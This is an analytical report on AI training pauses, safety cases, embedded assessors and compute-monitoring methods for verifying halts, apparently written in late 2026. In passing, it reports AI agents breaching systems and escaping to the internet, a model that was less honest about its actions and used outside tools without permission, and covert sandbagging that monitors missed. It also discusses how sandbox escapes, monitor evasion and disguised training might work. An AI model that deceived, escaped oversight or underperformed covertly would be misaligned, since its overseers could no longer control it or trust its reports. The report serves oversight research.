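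Anthropic's second hold delays the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei wanted the time to improve the protection of the company's weights and the alignment of its models. He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’* that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

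During a delay before pretraining, nobody can steal the dangerous checkpoint or lose control of it, because it doesn't exist yet. This kind of hold also leaves the most room for other work. Anthropic can continue RL on its existing models, and its researchers can spend the six weeks on experiments that improve the eventual run.

Anthropic has taken some steps that make this less likely. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that work on RL, pretraining and inference, and it is now moving more than 100 others. This enforces a slowdown, since the people who would have prepared the next run are doing other work. Before adopting major new algorithms in training, Anthropic also assesses whether they are safe and whether it can still monitor a model that uses them. This hold on methods could catch a problem that a hold on one model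 would miss, such as a technique that makes every later model's reasoning harder to read.

The blog Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the delay happened, because nobody saw the original November date and nobody will see pretraining start. But the blog also supplies the best evidence that it did happen. Anthropic had already told investors, in the share-sale prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it was delaying pretraining of a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the delay is very likely real. The prospectus doesn't establish how much the delay hurt the company, since a run that wasn't quite ready in November would have slipped anyway.

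Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. If a rival were delaying its own training at the same time, as OpenAI did in September, Anthropic would lose less of its lead.

Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, which several news reports left out. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and the distinction can be very hard to draw. For example, fixing a faulty grader in an RL environment helps alignment by removing an opportunity to cheat, but it also makes the training more effective.

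Gupta quotes Amodei comparing a legally required wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. A 14-day wait would slow research very little if Anthropic finished a frontier model every 90 days and each one made research 20% faster than the one before. Anthropic could still use the previous model during the wait, so it would lose only the extra 20% for two weeks, or a little under three days of research at the old speed. With a 90-day wait, the longest that Amodei wants in law, it would lose 18 days. The losses would be much larger if each new model doubled the speed of research, which is the situation the wait is meant for.

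For now, the wait is probably more valuable as time for testing. If Anthropic uses the two weeks this way, staff can look for bad behaviour before they give the model a role in building its successor, where it might sabotage the work or pass on its own faults.

These measures are not a first step towards a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

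### Ratings, incidents and precaution

OpenAI has made few of its training holds under its written training rule. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face had no Critical rating, so the rule didn't apply to it. OpenAI stopped the jobs involved because of what the agents had done.

Only the restrictions on Astra that began on 7 August followed directly from a capability assessment, and that assessment was preliminary. OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra's capabilities as reasons for the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run. According to Fortune, it also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with its later statement that it paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden its infrastructure. If the pause began immediately, it would have ended before 7 August, so Astra's rating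 can't have prompted it.

The September pause clearly followed an incident. Anthropic's pause of its RL environments probably did too, because the company had recently found, as Axios reported, that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Its pretraining delay and 14-day wait were precautionary. The wait is the only one of these holds that will recur even if no one rates a model or reports an incident.

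An incident is in some ways a better trigger for a pause than a rating. It needs no benchmark, a model can't avoid it by underperforming on a test, and managers find it hard to dispute. But by the time an incident happens, somebody may already have been harmed, as Hugging Face was. The trigger also depends on staff recognising an incident. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and getting onto the internet, but the tests went on for almost two months. In September, monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and OpenAI dates its pause from about the same day.

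## Deciding when a restriction may be lifted

A monitor can trigger a hold within minutes, but people decide when to lift it, and by then the company has expensive work waiting. Even a very broad training halt is weak if an executive can end it just by announcing that enough has changed. The strength of a restriction therefore depends largely on who can lift it and what evidence they must see first.

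### Who decides at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends whether to lift a restriction, the company's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees both. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, so one person makes the final decision. That person can also accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards.

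The SAG can't block a decision, and OpenAI says it has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and may decide without consulting the group. OpenAI also expects the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which is sensible for a product launch but discourages it from recommending a broad halt. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that by April 2025 OpenAI had put all its safety governance under the SAG, so no stronger internal group oversaw safety.

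Only the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, a power it also had under the 2023 beta. Its committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board's power works better for releases than for training, because OpenAI can still withdraw a model a month after release, but a month after training resumes, a more capable checkpoint already exists. The board would need to hear about a resumption beforehand, and the framework doesn't require leadership to tell it.

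The November 2026 document on managing frontier risk gives leadership similar discretion. OpenAI writes that its decisions about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Read literally, this wording would let leadership move a model from research to internal use without the SAG seeing the evidence.

OpenAI once shared some of its power to approve releases with Microsoft. In 2023 it described a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. However, Microsoft had its own commercial reasons to want models released, and the board had no role in deciding whether to train them.

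### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Before the company went ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, but they did not need the approval of either.

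The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. In principle, this was a stronger check than the SAG, because the chief executive needed a second person's approval. But the officer was also a senior executive, with much the same interest in the company's success as the chief executive.

Version 3 relies more on Risk Reports, and Anthropic itself seems to decide when its current pretraining delay should end.

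### How a safety case works

Both companies need a way to decide, based on test results, whether to lift a restriction. In August, OpenAI kept its largest RL run on hold until it could "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A condition like that doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or what it has to prove.

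A safety case is meant to fix this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including fine-tuning a model and adding safeguards to it, so by that definition safety training needs a safety case too.

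A safety case starts with a claim about a particular activity, such as "We can train this checkpoint in this cluster for a month without unacceptable risk of escape." That claim specifies the model, the place, the period and the danger, so it is much better than "The model is safe," which is too vague to test.

The developer then breaks the main claim into smaller ones and explains why it follows from them. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists several claims that a developer could make about harm from a misaligned model: that the model can't carry out long tasks alone, that its values or its obedience rule out the harm, that overseers would catch it in time, or that the system gives it no way to act.

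Each smaller claim needs evidence. For claims about oversight, OpenAI suggests training a model to be as hostile as possible and measuring how often the monitors catch it. For claims about containment, it suggests "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to break a deliberately weaker version of the security controls. A model that can't break the weaker controls probably can't break the real ones.

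Finally, the safety case has to state the residual risk, meaning what could still go wrong and how likely that is. Stating this risk forces the company to be clear about what it would be accepting, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it.

The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. In the nuclear industry, a regulator can read the case and refuse a licence, whereas at OpenAI the company's own executives read it.

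### What OpenAI requires before a run continues

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, three days before it ended its second training pause. The paper proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. It was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into settled practice.

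The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. On alignment, OpenAI wants staff to find and fix RL environments that reward cheating. The Indian Express adds that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide its thinking. On containment, staff should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

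*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the most detailed account of the review process. After the training team writes its case, another staff member looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and sets out both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run.

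This is a much stronger check than the SAG, because the head of safety alone can keep a run on hold. The other vetoes belong to people whose job is research, but this matters little because an extra veto can only make a run harder to resume. However, the 2025 framework still gives the chief executive all final decisions, which would favour the chief executive in a dispute over resuming a run that the head of safety had vetoed. OpenAI should settle this conflict when it writes the new rules.

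Senior leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that this would count in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it may also encourage them to argue that an incident was minor.

OpenAI also wants staff to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as writing training data or grading other models. This matters when a company lifts a hold, because restarting from a clean checkpoint does little good if the misaligned model wrote the training data.

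An approval can also lapse, which puts the hold back in place without the leaders having to meet again. OpenAI wants a plan ready to immediately pause every run that depends on a safety case if someone finds a problem that undermines it, such as a new security flaw. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

By November the company required some of what it had previously only said developers should do. According to Raj, every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI's shutdown system checks that a job is still authorised each time it requests output from a model, and refuses all requests if the system fails. Staff can therefore quickly stop the jobs that rely on a safety case by withdrawing its approval.

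The September guidelines cover only RL training. For internal and external deployment, OpenAI relies on the safety reviews between stages that it described in November. Reviewers assess whether the safeguards are good enough for what the model can do and what it can access. They also consider how easily monitors can spot bad behaviour, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to supervise than one that cheats without mentioning it.

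GPT-6.1 Astra failed before external deployment. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about two ways the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Nobody had to lift the hold, because OpenAI scrapped the release and moved on to a different version. It hopes to use the same base model for further RL runs.

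Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. The decision is therefore weaker evidence about the review process. A better test would be a model that customers badly wanted but reviewers thought unsafe.

thezvi doubts that the safety-case plan is enough but thinks it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it. That seems about right. The plan makes someone write down why a run is safe and gives several people the power to disagree, and OpenAI had published nothing comparable for training runs before.

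On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits, the first of which would make building more capable models depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This would be a demanding test, because OpenAI's monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate errors when the company told the model to underperform covertly. A reviewer applying this condition would want a much better result before approving a more capable successor.

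### An example: resuming one RL run

Suppose a developer pauses an RL run because the model reached an outside website. Staff fix the flaw and ask to train for another 30 days. The table gives a simplified safety case with invented numbers.

| Part of the case | What the training team writes | Why a reviewer might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Training this checkpoint for 30 days in the rebuilt cluster carries an acceptably low risk of an unnoticed escape | Nobody has defined "acceptably low", or the claim ignores another danger, such as theft of the weights |
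| Argument | An unnoticed escape requires the model to get out of the sandbox and the monitors to miss it | The model might disable the monitors on its way out |
| Evidence on containment | The developer's strongest model tried to escape 300 times and never succeeded | The testers gave it less time or fewer tools than the model will have during the run |
| Evidence on monitoring | The monitors caught 190 of 200 simulated escapes | Staff designed the simulations, and a model may do something they didn't think of |
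| Residual risk | At most about a 2.5% chance of an unnoticed escape | The reviewers will accept no more than 1% |

The 2.5% comes from combining the two tests. After 300 failed escape attempts, the success rate could still be as high as about 1% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. The monitors missed 5% of the simulated escapes, so each attempt has up to a 0.05% chance of succeeding unnoticed. If the model makes about 50 attempts in 30 days, a rate estimated from earlier logs, the total risk is up to roughly 2.5%.

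To get below 1%, the testers would need about 750 failed attempts instead of 300. Reviewers could also approve only ten days of training, which would lower the risk for that period to about 0.8%. But three ten-day approvals in a row add up to the original 2.5% unless the developer gathers new evidence each time.

The dissent report should probably concentrate on the calculation's assumption that the monitors are as likely to catch a model that has beaten the sandbox as any other model. A model clever enough to escape may also be good at avoiding detection. If the monitors missed half of the successful escapes, the risk would be about 22%, and extra containment tests alone would be an expensive way to reduce it.

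The model will also change during the run, so the evidence may be out of date by the end of the month. This is a good reason to approve short periods and repeat the tests on each new checkpoint.

If the leaders approve the run and someone finds a new hole in the sandbox on day 12, the evidence on containment no longer holds. The developer should pause the run and fix the hole, and the team has to make its case again.

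### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

The people who approve a safety case all work for the company that wants to train the model. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro reports that these agreements were also meant to support OpenAI's commitments under a White House accord. thezvi sets out many of the terms.

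| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, including failures that its tests and monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope; the two have yet to agree on a broader test of the monitors |
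| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's work is the closest to testing a safety case. It will assess four claims:

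- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

A single clear counterexample could refute any of the first three claims, but finding none is much weaker evidence that they are true. How weak depends on the fourth claim, because if models can subvert their developers without revealing it in their reasoning, a record of internal use may show no incidents only because nobody noticed them.

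Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned by talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms protect the overall verdict fairly well, but readers may have to trust parts of it without seeing the evidence.

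Under the announced terms, assessors can only report their findings, not stop a run or a release, and their reports may come too late for a particular decision. If Apollo's four months began when OpenAI signed the agreement, they will end in mid-March 2027, and a run that OpenAI restarted in December could be over by then. An internal reviewer could still use an early finding to justify a veto.

### Is this employee-level access?

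Critics argue that OpenAI's pilot falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An ordinary employee would be able to talk to colleagues and read those messages.

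Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a problem is therefore unlikely to raise it with Apollo.

thezvi makes what may be the most important criticism, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had also proposed a broader survey of misalignment than OpenAI agreed to. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment.

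OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson for the company, said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors are getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

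Ahmad's point is fair, because access to unreleased checkpoints and training records is very valuable, and METR couldn't study the largest RL run without it. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI promised employee-like access in September and offered something narrower in November. The programme is useful as a first pilot, but it falls far short of the pledge.

In thezvi's view, Anthropic's assessors don't get full access like employees have. The outside reviewers of its Risk Reports can dispute the company's reasoning, but their criticism doesn't automatically stop a training run.

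### Compliance reviews

The four assessments mostly test whether OpenAI's models and safeguards work, while a compliance review checks whether the company followed its own rules. In 2025 Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed that independent third parties review AI developers' compliance with their safety frameworks. They acknowledged that these reviews cost money, can damage a company's reputation, and can create security risks by exposing sensitive information.

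After a company lifts a hold, the reviewer could check whether someone wrote a dissent report, whether the training team answered it, whether every leader with a veto saw the case, and whether any jobs started before approval. The reviewer should be able to answer these questions from the company's records and doesn't have to be an expert in alignment.

The reviewer would have more trouble with OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. The reviewer could easily check that the SAG had judged the safeguards sufficient, but would find it much harder to show that the judgement was wrong. A company could therefore pass a compliance review because its paperwork was complete, even if its decisions were poor. Precise rules, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, are much easier to review.

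Anthropic committed in version 2 of its policy to commission a review of its procedural compliance about once a year. OpenAI's September guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify a safety case. A compliance reviewer normally reports after the fact and can't stop anything. A company could let the reviewer block a paused run by agreeing in advance not to resume it until the reviewer had confirmed that the company followed the procedure. This would add a few days to the pause, which seems minor if the run has already been on hold for weeks.

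### Whistleblowers

If a company lifts a hold too early, its employees may know long before outsiders do. OpenAI's framework allows any employee to raise concerns about a possible violation. The company promises to investigate and, if the report is correct, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action." Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. An employee could use this to find out that leadership had overruled the SAG.

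The September guidelines would give staff more information. During an investigation of a serious incident, they could request the original records of what the agents did and samples of the misaligned model's behaviour. OpenAI would also publish its findings once the investigation ended. But an employee who spots a problem can only report it, unless they hold a veto or control the shutdown system.

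Reporting can be risky. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, apparently for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi takes no position on whether the firings were justified but thinks they could discourage others from talking to assessors. The list of approved contacts probably makes this worse.

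California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Outside assessors aren't among the recipients it lists. An OpenAI safety researcher who believed the company had restarted a dangerous run would probably have more legal protection if they told the attorney general than if they told Apollo.

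## Verifying a training halt through chips and data centres

A whistleblower may reveal that a developer has restarted a halted run, but outsiders can't rely on this. OpenAI's September pause ended three weeks before the company said so. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence of what AI chips are doing, such as traces of model weights in the chips' memory, the power they draw, and the data that enters and leaves the data centre. This approach is called compute monitoring.

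Many researchers in this field have treaties between rival states in mind. The same methods could help a government check on a company in its own country, which should be easier because the company has no state helping it hide anything.

### What the developer is claiming

A developer that announces a halt could be making any of these claims:

- No large training run is under way.
- Nobody is training this particular model further.
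- The developer's chips are doing only permitted work.

Large training runs are the easiest to look for because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks. But finding none is weak evidence that a developer has obeyed a halt, since a short RL run on a small part of a cluster could make the halted model more dangerous. An inspector might also find a large run that breaks no rule, because the developer is openly training a different model.

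A hold on Astra, for instance, is a promise about one model. To check it, an inspector has to match the weights on a chip to a particular checkpoint, and power readings aren't enough to do that. The developer could also train a copy in another building, so the inspector needs to know where all the developer's chips are.

Proof that only permitted work is running would confirm a training halt, as long as the permitted list excludes the forbidden training and there are no hidden chips. This kind of proof is the hardest to get because the inspector has to account for everything that is running. Customers kept using OpenAI's products during the September pause, so an inspector couldn't have verified it just by looking for idle machines.

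*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and they have to rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. Verifying a halt means checking that training did not happen, so it depends mostly on the search for undeclared work.

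### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for catching training runs that break a rule. It works as follows:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each AI chip. They can start at the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make suitable chips in 2023.
2. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) freezes the chip and copies the piece of the model's weights in its memory. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer stores the copy, and the hash goes somewhere the developer can't change it.
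3. For every run, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints saved along the way. Inspectors receive only hashes of it.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer has to supply the transcript of the run that produced those weights. Inspectors then recompute a few segments of that run to see whether the transcript is genuine.

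To recompute a segment, inspectors load one checkpoint, train it for *k* steps on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next recorded checkpoint. They accept the segment if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a small tolerance. The tolerance can't be zero, because hardware noise makes the weights diverge even when two runs follow the same steps on the same data.

The snapshots have to come at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. Shavit would also require every run to start from weights generated in a known way, so that a developer can't pass off one long run as several short ones.

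Shavit's scheme mainly targeted training runs above a certain size, but it could be adapted to a halt on one model. On the first day of the halt, the developer would register a hash of the frozen checkpoint. Any later training transcript that started from that checkpoint would reveal a violation. If the developer was only serving the model to customers, its weights wouldn't change, and every snapshot should match part of the registered files. Checking this would be much simpler than recomputing a training run, although the developer would also have to register any compressed version it served.

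Shavit presents the scheme as a high-level design with open problems. The most serious is probably that a developer could submit a false transcript, which describes a permitted training run but leads to the same weights. Researchers have already defeated earlier methods of proving how a developer trained a model, and a developer hiding a forbidden run would have more information than those researchers had, including the true transcript. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. The same chips can run climate models and other scientific work, so Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt from logging until inspectors can reliably recognise training.

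Later work has improved the recomputation step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides fine-tuning into blocks that a customer can recompute separately. The hashes must match exactly, but the numerical results may differ within a set tolerance. *OVIG* (2026) replays training that a model's owner has outsourced, but does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, the running record used to calculate each update. *Training Witnesses* (2026) checks the full optimizer state and combines these checks with signed records of the software that ran. These methods make it harder to lie about a declared run, but they can't show that no other run took place, so verifying a halt still depends on the chip directory and random inspections.

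### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a developer uses a fraction *f* of its chips for forbidden work, and inspectors choose *n* chips at random. The probability that any one chosen chip is not used for forbidden work is 1 − *f*. If the developer has far more chips than the inspectors sample, the choices are nearly independent, so the probability that the sample includes no chips used for forbidden work is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one is therefore about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

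For a 95% chance of success, (1 − *f*)ⁿ can be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*). If 1% of the chips carry forbidden work, this is 2.996 ÷ 0.01005, or 298.1, so inspectors need to check 299 chips.

An inspection may also fail to recognise a chip used for prohibited training. If it detects such a chip with probability *q*, the chance of catching the developer on each draw falls from *f* to *qf*, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

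| Share of chips with forbidden work | Chips to inspect with a perfect test | With a test that catches 80% of guilty chips | With a test that catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

A small forbidden run increases the number of chips inspectors must check more than a mediocre test does. Halving the test's success rate doubles that number, while cutting the run to a tenth of its size multiplies it by ten. The number also rises with the size of the fleet, because the same run uses a smaller share of the chips. A forbidden run on 1,000 chips uses 1% of a fleet of 100,000 but only 0.2% of a fleet of 500,000, where inspectors would need to check 1,497 chips.

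False alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests. If a test wrongly flags 1% of compliant chips, 299 inspections of a compliant developer will produce about three false alarms. Inspectors therefore need a second test that is more reliable, even if it is slower, before they accuse anyone.

Short halts are harder to check. In Shavit's example, each chip logs a snapshot once every ten days on average. A chip that does forbidden work for 30 days has a 95% chance of logging it, but over 11 days, the length of OpenAI's September pause, the chance falls to 67%. If 1% of chips did forbidden work, inspectors would need to examine 448 chips instead of 299. More frequent snapshots would fix this, but each one freezes a chip, and in a large run the other chips may have to wait for it.

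Shavit estimated that catching any training run of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Smaller runs require many more inspections to catch. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit estimated that it would take 60 inspections a year to catch a run of about 10²⁶ operations and 24,300 to catch one the size of GPT-3. A few weeks of further reinforcement learning on a halted model could easily be closer in size to the GPT-3 run.

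### Several layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance by itself. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices (network taps and sensors that measure things like power). The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

Several layers of verification are harder to evade than one because a developer has to defeat all of them. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But some layers share weaknesses. A developer with a secret data centre escapes the chip logs, network taps and power sensors at the known sites. Intelligence agencies, former employees and the chip directory are more likely to expose it.

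The layer that relies on people is also the closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until the underlying research progresses substantially, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. It is unclear how well these programmes and interviews work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

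Scher and Thiergart (2024) are similarly cautious about the technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they conclude that many of the ideal solutions are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place.

That is probably how an inspector would have to check a halt at a single company in 2026. The inspector could register the frozen checkpoint, ask for a list of running jobs, then visit randomly chosen servers and compare their jobs with the list. OpenAI's shutdown system already gives every research job an identity number, so the company should have such a list. It could falsify the list, but the engineers who ran the forbidden job would have to lie about it in interviews. Embedded assessors might do some of this work if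 their agreements covered it.

### Building the check into the hardware

A more ambitious idea is to make the chips themselves trustworthy. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would sign statements about what the AI chip has done, which outsiders could verify without seeing the work itself. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the system would wipe the secret signing key and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

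The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a restricted checkpoint, so inspectors would no longer have to catch the developer afterwards. But whoever controls the rules would have great power over other people's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which seems essential for a device like this.

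*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses both new designs and ways to retrofit existing equipment. One option repurposes the component that connects a chip to the network. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes the devices as "conceptual hardware modules", and no complete working version seems to exist.

Limits on the connections between chips are closer to practical use. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that serve it to customers. If small groups of chips have only slow links to other groups, they can still serve a model, but training it across many groups becomes impractical. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI accelerators in which these limits separated training from inference. It also mentions a 2026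 prototype by Amodo, a hardware company, that limits the connections of a single server tray. These limits would suit a halt that allowed chips only to serve models to customers.

Network taps record traffic instead of restricting it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a device that hashes all data entering or leaving a data centre (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). An inspector can later choose some hashes and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility, where staff rerun the work to check that it was what the developer declared. By the same sampling formula, an inspector who checks 3,200 randomly chosen records has a 96% chance of finding a false one if 0.1% are false.

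The device is only a design so far, although its inventors think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Taps at the boundary make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but they don't directly prevent the work. A developer could go on training a halted model inside and keep the new checkpoint there until the taps were removed. Cankaya and colleagues are also studying taps on the connections inside a data centre, which might detect such training.

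### Telling training from inference

In 2026 several researchers tested whether a chip's physical behaviour shows that it is being used for training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Its classifier averaged 98% accuracy across twenty ways of disguising training but only 43% on the hardest. A more basic problem is that the operator's own software reports these readings, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones.

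An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Training stands out mainly because updating the model's weights produces a distinct electrical pattern.

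They also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. A classifier that had not been trained on the disguise being tested caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small weight updates into ordinary inference, and the classifier caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the update itself raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, a substantial delay for a developer in a hurry.

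In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that learned what the operator's declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and raised an alarm at anything else. In the main test, the declared work was inference or idling, and the hidden training came in bursts of five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that counted in the test, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

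This fits a halt well, because the developer can declare what it still plans to run. But the monitor's reliability depends on the recordings used to set it up. Kimpson found that including about 5% training in the recordings that set the alarm threshold was enough to stop the monitor from detecting the best-hidden run, and no extra alarms revealed the failure. The absence of alarms is therefore poor evidence that no training is happening. Inspectors have to supervise the setup, and they should periodically run their own training to test the alarm.

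Both external-probe experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, tiny by frontier standards. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting large training runs from a whole building's power use. It looks for the rhythm created when thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise hid at most 13% of runs for a whole day, and in small-scale experiments it required roughly two to four times as much computing to train a model equally well. The results are promising, but the power readings were simulated rather than taken from a real data centre.

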